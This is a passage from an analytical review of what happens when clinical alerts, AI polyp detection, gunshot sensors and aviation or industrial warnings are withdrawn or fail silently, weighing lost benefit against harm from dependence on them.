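Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that in the same data, doctors found roughly twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without AI as in those with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) points out that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them, and attributes the gap to unmeasured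 differences between the patients. That explanation is more plausible, but if the study's matching left differences that large, the study is also less reliable evidence that nobody lost any skill.

Trainees may never acquire the skill. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weakness until someone takes it away. A small randomised trial in another field supports the concern. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a coding task with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

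Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the reverse in colonoscopy. They compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with and without AI. The AI-trained group's adenoma detection rate was 5.3 points higher (confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). This group also spent 0.8 minutes longer on inspection. If they were now working without AI, that could be a useful habit they had learned from training with it. The narrow confidence interval is misleading because it reflects 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and one or two naturally careful doctors could produce the whole difference.

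### Emergency doctors and a quieter alert

Colonoscopy researchers have mostly compared doctors with their own earlier performance. *A Retrospective Analysis of Interruptive versus Non-interruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Pevnick, Li and colleagues, 2013) instead compared doctors who had lost an alert with doctors who had never had it. The study covered 42 emergency physicians at a large American hospital. The original alert interrupted physicians and had helped them identify patients who needed contact isolation, meaning precautions against spreading an infection by touch. The hospital replaced it with a similar alert that did not interrupt.

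Doctors identified 24% of the patients who needed isolation when they had the interruptive alert. With the quiet alert, doctors who had used the interruptive one identified 14% (confidence interval 9% to 21%), while those who had never used it identified 7% (3% to 13%).

If we treat the quiet alert as equivalent to no alert, M_on is 24%, M_off is 14% and M_never is 7%. The doctors lost 10 percentage points of a 17-point gain and kept 7. This retained benefit suggests that they had learned from the old alert which patients to look for.

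The difference between 14% and 7% is only just significant (p = 0.05), and the hospital did not randomly assign doctors to the old alert. Doctors who had never seen it had presumably joined more recently and may have known less about the hospital's isolation rules. The quiet alert could also still jog the memory of anyone who recognised it. Still, if losing an interruptive alert had made these doctors much worse than their unexposed colleagues, the difference should have been visible here.

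### Skill, attention and abandoned checks

The Polish study is the only direct study of lost unassisted skill in medical AI that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found. The review classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The finding may not reflect lost skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose an ability in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

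If the effect is real, reduced attention is a better explanation. Besides the eye-tracking experiment, Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments studied people while they had AI or expected to have it, so neither shows that attention stays low after the AI is withdrawn.

The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was marking the screen, so they knew when they were working without it. If their attention had slipped, knowing that the AI was off for the day was not enough to restore it. That would be a problem for a hospital that expects nurses to become vigilant again within a shift of losing an alert. But the AI was coming back within days, which may matter. In Norway it was not coming back so soon, and the experienced doctors' examinations after removal took place, on average, about four months later than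 their examinations with AI. Any loss of attention had mostly disappeared over that period, or had never occurred. Nobody seems to have published week-by-week detection rates after a removal, which would show whether detection dips briefly in a way that an average over several months would miss.

The clearest example of lost skill comes from accountants. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had gone far longer without practice than the Polish doctors, and the software had been doing the tasks for them, whereas a doctor using AI during a colonoscopy still examines the whole bowel. It is unknown how long clinicians take to relearn a skill like this, because none of the colonoscopy studies showed a loss of skill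 and then followed the doctors as they regained it.

Colonoscopy is a poor test of whether people abandon manual checks, because doctors using AI still have to inspect the colon themselves. In Norway, doctors spent slightly longer on the inspection with AI, so they were not cutting it short. But a hospital can stop screening rounds on a ward completely, and without them even skilled, attentive nurses may miss patients the rounds would have found. No study of sepsis alerts appears to have measured how often hospitals drop these rounds or how long they take to restart them.

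## What happens when alerts vanish through outages or unnoticed faults?

If hospitals depend on their alerts, a sudden loss should do more damage than a planned one like the pause at Michigan, because staff have had no time to restart a screening round or find paper forms. Sudden losses range from one alert that stops without anyone noticing to a cyberattack that shuts down most of a hospital's computers. Researchers have measured deaths mainly in the larger events, where it is hardest to tell how much a missing alert contributed.

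### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can disturb the thyroid, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. Its record system reminded doctors when a patient had been on the drug for at least a year with no test in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for 40. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed what followed in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*.

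Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Those who started after the change got none, but they wouldn't have triggered one in their first year. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly, with no sudden drop to notice. The fault lasted more than three years, until Wright happened to demonstrate the reminder in February 2013 and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. The team estimated that 9,774 of about 33,300 expected reminders never appeared. One patient can trigger many reminders, so the number of patients affected was smaller.

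The team then plotted how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had fired over the years and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days between 2009 and 2011. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the system always treated them as false and the reminder could not fire. About 208 reminders were lost each day, or 176,708 in all. Someone later removed the conditions, which ended the fault before the team discovered it. The hospital's change log recorded neither edit, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause.

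Wright and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients had the tests or whether anyone was harmed. Doctors may have needed the reminders even though nobody noticed for years that they were missing. Doctors who tested on schedule anyway, or who always ignored the reminders, would not have noticed the loss, but neither would a doctor who relied on them completely, because a patient with a missing reminder looks the same as a patient who is up to date.

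The amiodarone reminder fires only for patients who have not had a recent thyroid test. It fired much more often as soon as the hospital repaired it, so some of the patients affected by the fault were overdue. This only hints that the fault reduced testing, because some patients are overdue even when the reminder works. A better test would compare thyroid testing in patients on the old code, who still got reminders, with testing in patients on the new code, who did not. The hospital treated both groups at the same time, so the comparison would be a good natural experiment, but nobody seems to have published it.

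The lead fault may have done less harm than you would expect from the number of missing reminders. Doctors had other prompts, because Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests and the reminders for one- and three-year-olds kept working. A child who missed the test at two might still have been tested at three, though after another year of possible exposure.

Faults that produce too many alerts are noticed much sooner. When a software upgrade at the same hospital made the system recommend a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, users complained immediately. A hospital that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss faults that stop alerts from appearing.

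Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of these, 27 (93%) had seen decision support malfunction at their own organisation, and about two thirds said it happened at least once a year. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The 93% also covers every kind of malfunction, not only those that stopped alerts. But 24 of the 29 had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reviewing reports on how their alerts performed, so they had probably missed some silent faults.

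Later work suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar faults across organisations and record systems, often after someone updated a code or upgraded the software. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases, and in some of them, alerts failed to fire.

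These were mostly simple rules, and a predictive alert could fail in a way that is harder to notice. If a laboratory renamed one of the many tests a sepsis model uses, the model might keep running without that result and score some patients too low. Staff would still see alerts every day and have little reason to suspect that any were missing.

### Test results that did not reach the doctor

A different unnoticed fault did have a measured effect on care. Blood in the stool can be a sign of bowel cancer, so a patient who tests positive for it needs prompt follow-up. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a configuration error that kept some of these results from the patient's primary care doctor. The error affected only alerts that the software assigned to a designated laboratory provider, so the other alerts serve as a comparison group.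 The table gives the share of positive tests without timely follow-up.

| Alerts | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by the error | 29.9% of 117 | 5.4% of 55 |
| Not affected | 4.5% of 243 | 6.6% of 75 |

The rate fell by 24.5 percentage points among the affected alerts and rose by 2.1 among the others, so the fault's estimated effect was about 27 points. The improvement came immediately after the repair and lasted for the next four months. This is strong evidence that a silent fault can delay care for many patients. About 70% of the affected patients still had timely follow-up during the fault, presumably because someone else saw the result.

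Losing the bowel-cancer alert should do more harm than losing a sepsis alert, because the bowel-cancer alert delivered the test result itself. A sepsis alert interprets vital signs and test results that a nurse can usually look up anyway. It is unclear how much of the delay was dependence harm. If the clinics had once sent these results on paper and stopped when the alerts arrived, some patients would have been better off under the old arrangement.

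### A few hours without the record system

Staff at least know when a whole record system fails. Such failures are common. In a government survey reported by the trade news site Healthcare Dive, 59% of American hospitals had an unplanned outage in 2014, and about a quarter of those delayed care as a result.

*Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 4/15/19* (Dr. Jayne, 2019), a column on the health technology site HIStalk, describes a Mayo Clinic study of how outages affect surgical patients. Over six years, the researchers found 176 unplanned outages that lasted more than an hour. They matched more than 4,000 patients whose operations overlapped with an outage to a similar number whose operations did not. Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups, but operations took about 10% longer and hospital stays were about 4% longer in the outage group.

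Outages may not fully explain the longer operations. A six-hour operation is more likely to overlap with an outage than a one-hour one, so the outage group would tend to include longer operations even if outages delayed nobody. Patients who need long operations also tend to stay in hospital longer.

The finding on deaths is reassuring but imprecise. If 1.5% of such patients normally die within 30 days, a study of this size has a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, or a third of the normal rate. Most failures were also partial, affecting one or more of seven systems, such as the one for viewing scans. With an outage every 12 days on average, Mayo's staff had plenty of practice working around them. Staff also watch the vital signs of patients under anaesthetic continuously, so outages during surgery are a poor guide to the effects of outages on a ward at night.

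The outage of July 19, 2024 affected far more hospitals. It began when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. One doctor told Fortune (2024) that he could not open patients' records or send prescriptions electronically, and that his team had gone back to writing everything by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, based on internet scans the researchers were already running to detect ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to records and medical images, and fetal monitoring. Among the health organisations whose record systems stopped responding to the researchers' scans, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours.

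CrowdStrike told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had not checked whether the hospitals used its software and had ignored a separate Microsoft outage at the time. This is a reasonable objection to blaming CrowdStrike for every failure, but the effect on patients would be the same whichever company was at fault. Tully and colleagues also acknowledge that hospital staff might still have had access when the hospital's outside connection failed.

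They did not measure patient outcomes, and nobody appears to have published death rates or other outcomes for the outage since. A modest effect would be hard to detect. If those 759 hospitals normally had 500 deaths a day in total, a 5% rise on the day of the outage would be 25 deaths, but chance alone could move the daily count by about 44 in either direction.

### Weeks of disruption from ransomware

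Ransomware locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. An attack can disrupt a hospital for weeks, long enough for researchers to detect a change in deaths. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%.

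The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began because an attack changes who arrives afterwards. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients they admit may be more or less ill than usual. The attack could not have affected which patients had already been admitted.

The study uses difference-in-differences. It compares patients who were in the hospital when the attack began with patients who had gone home or died during the previous five weeks. The first group is sicker, because people with long stays are more likely to be in the hospital on any given day. To account for this, the study makes the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracts that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

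Finding comparable hospitals is difficult because attackers do not pick their victims at random. In 2019 the victims were larger on average than matched hospitals in the same states, and a larger share of their patients died in hospital (3.1% compared with 2.7%). The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group. Because these hospitals were also attacked, they should resemble the first victims in whatever makes a hospital an easy target. The two groups differ mainly in when the attack came, and none of the characteristics the researchers tested predicted that. This approach leaves few hospitals to compare with the later victims, because most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021.

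The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives both estimates with their standard errors, from which the intervals below are a rough calculation.

| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Extra deaths per 100 patients (95% interval) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) | 38% |

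The range of 34% to 38% reflects only the choice of comparison group, so it makes the result look more precise than it is. With statistical uncertainty included, the 34% estimate could be between 11% and 57%. The percentages also divide the extra deaths by the average death rate of everyone in the analysis, but patients in a hospital on a given day have a higher death rate. If their normal rate was about 6%, an extra 1.27 points would be a relative rise of 21%. The absolute figure of about 1.3 extra deaths per 100 patients is safer to use.

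An earlier working paper with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, reported a smaller rise of 0.77 points compared with hospitals in the same state, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points. The paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps the attacks brought forward some deaths that would have happened soon anyway, or kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice. But the rise was larger (1.28 to 1.87 points) in attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people.

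Few Medicare patients were in a hospital when an attack began, so the total number of deaths is small. SecureWorld (2024) reports an early estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among these patients over the six years.

### Planned changes of record system

Hospitals also replace their record systems deliberately, after months of training. Healthcare Dive describes a study comparing 17 American hospitals that began using a new system in 2011 or 2012 with 399 control hospitals. After the new systems were introduced, the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 6.74% to 7.15%, and safety incidents went from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions. The researchers did not consider either increase significant, and the result was similar whether a hospital was adopting electronic records or switching suppliers.

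Preparation probably helped these 17 hospitals fare better than the victims of ransomware, but they also had a working replacement when the old system was withdrawn, so their patients never had to do without one. The study therefore measures the effect of replacing a system rather than losing one, as with the hospitals that replaced one sepsis model with another. With only 17 hospitals, it could also have missed a small rise in deaths.

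### Dependence on records and dependence on alerts

Studies of hospitals that adopted electronic records help interpret the ransomware study. Of the 54 results in the review *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital*, 23 showed a significant fall in deaths, 29 no significant change and two a significant rise. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* compared 425 hospitals that adopted electronic records with 283 that did not and found no significant change in deaths in hospital. So a hospital that still worked on paper would probably have a death rate only slightly above that of one with electronic records.

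Suppose electronic records prevent a tenth of deaths. If the death rate with them is 3.7%, it would be about 4.1% at a hospital that had never had them (M_never), and it is about 5.0% at an attacked hospital (M_off). Of the 1.3-point increase, 0.4 points would be lost benefit and 0.9 would be dependence harm. An electronic hospital that loses its computers overnight could well do worse than if it had stayed with paper, because it lacks a paper hospital's bedside charts and clerks who know where to file them.

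This is better evidence of dependence harm than the alert studies provide, but far from conclusive. At the low end of the confidence interval, the attacks added only 0.4 points, and lost benefit could account for all of it. Attacks can also disable much more than the record system. In the working paper, hospitals' revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. A hospital that uses paper charts can still have a working scanner, so when an attack stops the scanner, part of the harm is the lost benefit of the scanner.

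Alerts are a small part of what a hospital loses when its record system fails. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, an account of a failure that lasted for days in a Swedish county, lists decision support as one of four main parts of a record system, along with the store of patient data, electronic ordering and the medication record. Neprash and colleagues did not separate hospitals that had sepsis alerts from those that didn't, so we can't tell how much of their 1.3 points came from losing the alerts. Most of it probably had nothing to do with them. A ward that loses only its sepsis alert still has its charts, laboratory and usual way of ordering drugs.

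The harm from losing an alert could still exceed the 1.3 points, because the staff of an attacked hospital know that their computers are down. They can check on patients more often, telephone the laboratory and work out an early warning score by hand. Nurses have no reason to do any of this when an alert fails silently. A silent fault can also last longer. The amiodarone reminder was faulty for more than three years, while the attacked hospitals were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks.

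## What happened when warning systems were withdrawn outside medicine?

Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, on September 22, 2024. Its police kept their cars, radios and 911 emergency line, so the effect of losing the alert should be easier to isolate than in a hospital ransomware attack, where staff also lose their charts and scanners. But two years later, researchers and politicians were still arguing about whether the shutdown had led to more deaths.

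### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter detects gunshots rather than predicting them. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) describes how it works. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up a bang, and software classifies it as gunfire or not and calculates where it came from. A reviewer at the company screens out false alarms before the police get the location. The alert comes too late to stop that shot, but it can bring officers to a victim sooner, including when nobody calls 911.

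The city installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with the most violent. When Mayor Brandon Johnson decided to end the contract, many people warned that police would respond more slowly and that violence would rise.

Police response times and violent crime both fell after Chicago shut down its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an analysis of city data led by the sociologist Rob Vargas. In the beats (small patrol areas) that used to have sensors, police responded to the most urgent emergencies 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Homicides in those beats were 32.1% lower in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and violent crime was 11.3% lower.

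The response times exclude calls about gunshots. Vargas told WTTW News that the police data did not always distinguish ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls about gunfire (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026). The 4.2-minute figure therefore covers other emergencies, such as burglaries in progress, but not shootings.

### Did other emergencies get faster help?

The six months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer, and the six months after were mostly autumn and winter. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that Chicago has fewer urgent calls in cold weather, and that this seasonal difference matters most in the high-crime areas where the sensors were. Response times also improved in beats that had never had sensors. The Justice Project's year-on-year comparison accounts for the seasons, and subtracting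 the change in beats without sensors accounts for citywide trends. The table gives the improvement in minutes.

| Periods compared | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

With both corrections, the improvement shrinks from 4.2 minutes to about 1.3. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, argues in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but the bottom row of the table contradicts this.

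The company has a better objection about timing. If the shutdown freed officers for other calls, the beats that lost their sensors should have had faster responses than the others at once. Their average response was only 0.7 minutes faster than elsewhere in October and 0.5 minutes faster in November, and the difference did not reach 2.5 minutes until December. The other beats are also mostly in calmer parts of the city, where response times may change for different reasons.

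The response-time records are also incomplete. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) notes that officers recorded when they arrived for only 49.3% of 6.5 million dispatched calls between 2017 and 2021. If officers became less likely to record slow arrivals after the shutdown, the average recorded response time would fall even if no one got help sooner.

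The best evidence that the alerts delayed other calls comes from when ShotSpotter was introduced. Because districts got it on different dates, Topper and Ferrazares could estimate its effect. Once a district had it, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send an officer to an urgent 911 call, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The one-minute delay is the more reliable finding, because about 45% of the arrival times were missing but none of the dispatch times were.

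In 2024 the police received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month that had no matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 urgent 911 calls. City Journal doubts that so few alerts could matter much, but a small amount of extra work can cause a long wait when every car is busy. Each alert occupied officers for about 20 minutes, and Topper and Ferrazares found longer delays on days with fewer officers on duty.

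Response times got worse when the alerts were introduced and improved after they were withdrawn, so the alerts probably delayed responses to other emergencies by about a minute. Withdrawing them therefore helped the people in those emergencies. A sepsis alert could similarly delay other patients' care if nurses leave them to answer false alarms, and a study that followed only patients with sepsis would not detect this delay.

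### What the fall in homicides can tell us

The 32% fall in homicides is much weaker evidence, because it could have happened even if the shutdown caused deaths. City Journal notes that murders fell by nearly half over four years both in Chicago and across the United States. Suppose the areas with sensors had 300 homicides in one year and would have had 170 the next year with the alerts still on. If the shutdown caused 34 additional deaths, the total would be 204, a 32% fall.

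Vargas accepts that he has not shown causation. He testified in June 2026, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers" (WBBM Newsradio, *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*). He told Axios that he planned to release a causal analysis in August (*Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*).

There was little reason to expect a surge in killings after the alerts were removed, because they don't appear to have prevented shootings. The criminologist Eric Piza compared areas with sensors to similar areas without them, and summarises the results in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. Officers responding to alerts stopped closer to the reported gunfire, and police recovered more illegal guns, but there were no fewer shootings. The more plausible danger of removing the alerts is that people who have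 been shot wait longer for help.

### Faster aid for shooting victims

Chicago police carry tourniquets and can treat a bleeding victim before an ambulance arrives. Shortly before the shutdown, the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) presented new data on the share of shooting victims who die. According to SoundThinking's summary, the share was 17% overall and about 4 percentage points lower in areas with sensors. With 2,124 shootings in those areas in 2023, that difference would amount to 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab estimated a roughly three-in-four chance that the system was saving lives on this scale.

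A later working paper, *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026), has a lower estimate. It covers more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024, and compares shootings on either side of the borders between districts with and without sensors, because neighbouring streets should be alike in most other ways. The estimate is about 49 fewer deaths a year, according to *Study*, a report on the paper for the news site CWB Chicago (Hecke, 2026). The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the question by that standard.

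They argue that the city did not need to wait for statistically significant results. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so the system would pay for itself by saving two lives every three years. They estimate a 70% to 99.6% chance that its benefits exceeded its costs. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter did not cause additional shootings.

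This is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but 49 lives a year looks too high. Police figures in CBS News' *Many Chicago aldermen decry pending removal of ShotSpotter gun detection tech* show that 143 victims received aid after an alert in the first eight months of 2024, or about 215 a year at that pace. For the estimate to be right, the alerts would have to save the lives of nearly a quarter of these victims, but only 17% of all shooting victims die.

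Officers may not have recorded all the aid they gave. Alerts can also help indirectly, since ambulance crews sometimes wait for police to make a scene safe. But on average police reached alerts only about 2.4 minutes sooner than 911 calls, and Piza cites a study in Camden, New Jersey, where faster transport did not lower the death rate.

Only seven of the 143 victims had no matching 911 call. SoundThinking stresses that people report only about 12% of gunfire, based on data from Washington and Oakland, but most gunfire hits nobody, and neighbours seem far more likely to call when someone has been shot. The seven cases still matter because, without an alert, those victims might have waited much longer than two minutes.

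### Had Chicago come to depend on the alerts?

The figures of 49 and 85 lives are estimates of the lost benefit (M_never − M_on). The neighbouring districts never had sensors, and the data end in the month of the shutdown, so they cannot show whether Chicago is now worse off than if it had never bought the system.

A city that shuts off its gunshot sensors could be worse off than before it installed them if residents had stopped calling 911 because they assumed the microphones would alert the police. SoundThinking, which sells the sensors, cites an audit in Pittsburgh which found that 911 calls had fallen by half since the city adopted the system. The company presents this as a sign of how much the city needs its product. It could equally mean that residents had come to rely on the sensors. If they did not start calling again after a shutdown, some victims would wait longer for help than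 they would have before the sensors arrived. Less gunfire could also explain the fall in calls.

Piza's results suggest that the effect of gunfire sensors on calls to the police can vary between cities. In Kansas City, calls about gunfire fell in the area with sensors, but shootings, robberies and assaults with confirmed victims did not. This would be expected if people were relying on the sensors to report gunfire. In Chicago, calls did not fall. Most people there had probably kept the habit of calling, so any harm the shutdown caused because people had come to depend on the sensors is likely to be small.

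### A comparison that would settle it

Researchers could repeat the border comparison with shootings after September 2024. Suppose 17% of victims died on each side of a border before the sensors arrived, and 15% died on the side with sensors while they were on. If the death rate on that side has since risen to 18% and the rate on the other side is still 17%, two points of the rise are lost benefit, because they return the rate to its level before the sensors, and the third is dependence harm.

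Chicago alone has too few shootings for researchers to detect a dependence effect. If detecting ShotSpotter's benefit would take 87 years of data, detecting a smaller effect would take even longer. Pooling data from the cities that have dropped ShotSpotter would help, if researchers compared each city with similar places that kept it.

Researchers could also measure how long victims wait for help, which requires far fewer cases than counting deaths. But once the microphones are off, nobody knows when unreported shots were fired. Ideally, the sensors would have kept recording without sending alerts, so that researchers could see how long each victim waited. However, Vargas told the council that SoundThinking owns the sensor data, which would have made an independent study difficult.

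Chicago may get another chance to compare districts with and without gunshot alerts. Voters backed the return of gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On November 18 the city council gave officials 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city wants the new system to cover all of Chicago, which would leave no district without alerts for comparison. Switching it on in a few districts at a time, in random order, would allow a comparison until every district had it.

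### A missing alert over Überlingen

Air traffic controllers have a closer equivalent of a predictive alert, software that projects the paths of aircraft and warns the controller if two are about to come too close. On July 1, 2002, this warning was missing from a controller's screen in Zurich when a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

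Technicians were working on the main radar system that night. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the system was running in a fallback mode that did not display the visual conflict alert. To compensate, the centre had increased the minimum distance between aircraft from 5 to 7 nautical miles. One of the two controllers then went to rest, and the other had to handle all the traffic from two workstations with different radio frequencies.

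The remaining controller knew maintenance was under way but apparently did not know it had removed the visual alert. An audible alert still went off about half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

Other safeguards failed too. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that the telephones were out of service for planned maintenance and that someone had programmed the backup line incorrectly. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the two aircraft converging but could not get through to Zurich, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. When the Zurich controller finally saw the danger, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed him despite their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their system's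 instruction.

The visual alert would probably have given the controller more time, but a second controller or a working telephone might also have prevented the collision. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, rather than the controller, who was doing the work of at least two people.

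Dependence on the alerts may have affected staffing. A centre that had never had conflict alerts might have insisted on two controllers at night. If Skyguide tolerated having one because it trusted the software, then dependence contributed to the accident, but Skyguide may have tolerated it simply because nights were quiet. The wider spacing was a reasonable substitute for a better radar picture, but it could not help a controller who was looking at the other screen.

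### Take-off warnings that did not sound

An airliner needs its wing flaps and slats extended to take off safely at normal speeds. Pilots extend them while following a checklist, and a warning sounds if they start the take-off run without having done it. In two well-known crashes, the pilots forgot to extend them and the warning did not sound.

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after take-off from Detroit on August 16, 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended. It named the loss of electrical power to the take-off warning system as a contributing factor, but could not determine why the power was lost.

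Spanair Flight 5022, also an MD-82, crashed in Madrid on August 20, 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigators found that this crew, too, had not set the flaps and slats and had not caught the mistake with their checklists. The investigators could not establish for certain why the warning failed to sound.

In both cases a working warning would very probably have prevented the crash, because the pilots could have stopped on the runway. But these cases don't show how often losing a warning leads to harm. Investigators write reports on flights that crash, and calculating a rate also requires the number of flights that took off safely without a working warning.

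Suppose pilots forget to set the flaps on one take-off in 100,000, and the warning fails on one flight in 1,000. Among 100 million flights, 100,000 would have a failed warning, and one of those would crash. The other 99,999 would land safely, and in most cases nobody would know that the warning had failed. The accident report would describe the crash accurately but would not show that the risk per affected flight was one in 100,000.

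The crash reports also do not show whether the harm came from losing the warning's benefit or from pilots' dependence on it. Perhaps pilots take less care with the checklist because they expect a warning if they miss something. Testing this would require knowing how often pilots forget the flaps in aircraft with no warning system, which a crash report on an aircraft that had one does not show.

### Flying with a warning out of service

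Airlines can't ground an aircraft every time a part breaks, so regulators approve a minimum equipment list for each type. The list specifies what may be out of service at departure, for how long, and what the crew or mechanics must do instead. Any equipment that is essential to safe flight and not on the list must work. American lists set a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days for most items and a special limit for others.

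The ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft is in danger of flying into terrain, has a special limit. American rules have typically let an airliner fly without it for two flight days if the crew uses alternative procedures. Mechanics also label out-of-service equipment so the pilots know what they are missing, but the controller in Zurich had no such label.

The list works less well when one fault affects several systems. Before its last flight, the Spanair aircraft had returned from the runway because the heater on a temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should run only in the air. Mechanics disconnected the heater, as the list allowed, and had no reason to suspect another problem. But the same relay controlled the heater and the take-off warning, so the overheating probe may have been a symptom of the fault that disabled the warning.

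### Alarms in factories

Factories and refineries also use alarms for rising pressure or liquid levels, and some use predictive maintenance software, which estimates from vibration or temperature that a machine will soon fail. The accident reports have the same limits as those in aviation. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, workers overfilled a tower during start-up, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a high-level alarm had failed to sound and that a faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower was filling. As at Überlingen, several safeguards failed together, so the deaths can't all be attributed to one failed alarm.

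Predictive maintenance would be much easier to study. A plant with 400 similar pumps could turn off the predictions for a random half of them and count breakdowns over the next year. If the plant had cut its routine inspections when it bought the software, a third group with the old inspections and no predictions would show how much of any increase in breakdowns came from dependence on the predictions. Pumps break down more often than airliners crash, and the experiment would put nobody at risk if it were limited to equipment whose failure costs only money.

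## What happens when the alert being removed was itself harmful?

If an alert harms patients while it is running, M_on is higher than M_never. The lost benefit (M_never − M_on) is then negative, and switching the alert off should make patients safer. But staff may have learned bad habits from the alert, which could keep M_off above M_never long after the alert is removed.

### Kidney injury alerts in six hospitals

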